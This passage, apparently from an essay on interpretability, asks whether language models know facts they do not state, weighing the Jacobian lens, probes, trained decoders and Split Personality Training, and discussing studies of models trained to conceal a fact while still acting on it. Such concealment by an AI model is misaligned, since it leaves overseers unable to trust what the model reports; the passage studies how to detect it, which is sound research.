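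The researchers looked for similar states with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how activations affect a model's later output, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say that these reportable states lie in a band of intermediate layers.

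This approach avoids some of the problems with ordinary probes, because a pattern that only a probe could use would have no effect on the output. But an average over many contexts doesn't show that a state affects the answer in a particular one. A model can also be ready to express a concept without believing a claim that involves it. If a user asks whether the diamond has gone, the model may be ready to say "gone" whatever it represents about the vault. The lens is good evidence that some of a model's information is available for report, but not that the model believes or knows any particular claim.

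Other researchers have replaced the probe with a trained decoder that interprets activations. This can make it harder to tell whether an answer comes from the activations or from the decoder. If the decoder is a language model and answers that Paris is the capital of France, it may have taken the fact from its own weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes instead to train a second personality within the model to report on the first. The second personality has access to the model's own states, so outside knowledge is less of a concern, but it could still work out an answer that the model hadn't previously reached.

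### Should we say that the models know?

There is a reasonable case that models know things they don't say. We say that a witness knows more than she admits when her behaviour depends on a fact she denies, and the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained behave like that. The correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe picked out were hard to guess, and the models most likely got them from text that stated them. Mallen and colleagues found that an internal state that correlates with the truth can persist while the output is wrong. Each result has other possible explanations, but the idea that models store facts and don't always express them accounts for all three.

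The objection is that knowledge requires the information and the belief to concern the same fact, but these studies establish different parts of the account for different facts. Gekhman and colleagues show that a model carries information about ordinary facts, but not that it uses that information. Cywiński and colleagues show that a model uses the information it carries, but mostly for facts that the researchers made up. We can't simply combine the two results, because the interventions by Mallen and colleagues suggest that the states a probe reads best may not be the ones that affect the output most.

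The objection to saying that Gemma knows who makes the Volvo B58 seems to me decisive on present evidence, since nobody has shown that Gemma has the relevant belief. The case for knowledge is stronger for the coded instruction, because a single experiment covers most of the steps from the fact to the model's behaviour.

Researchers could trace the same path from text to internal state to behavior for a fact learned in training by extending the experiment in which one copy of a model reads that Angeli was Austrian. They could use an invented woman's birthplace, train both copies to avoid naming it, and look for an internal state that still differs between them. If changing this state in one copy also changed its advice about which country's consulate she should contact for a birth certificate, then the state would depend on what the texts stated, and the model would be using it as we would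 expect it to use a belief about her birthplace.
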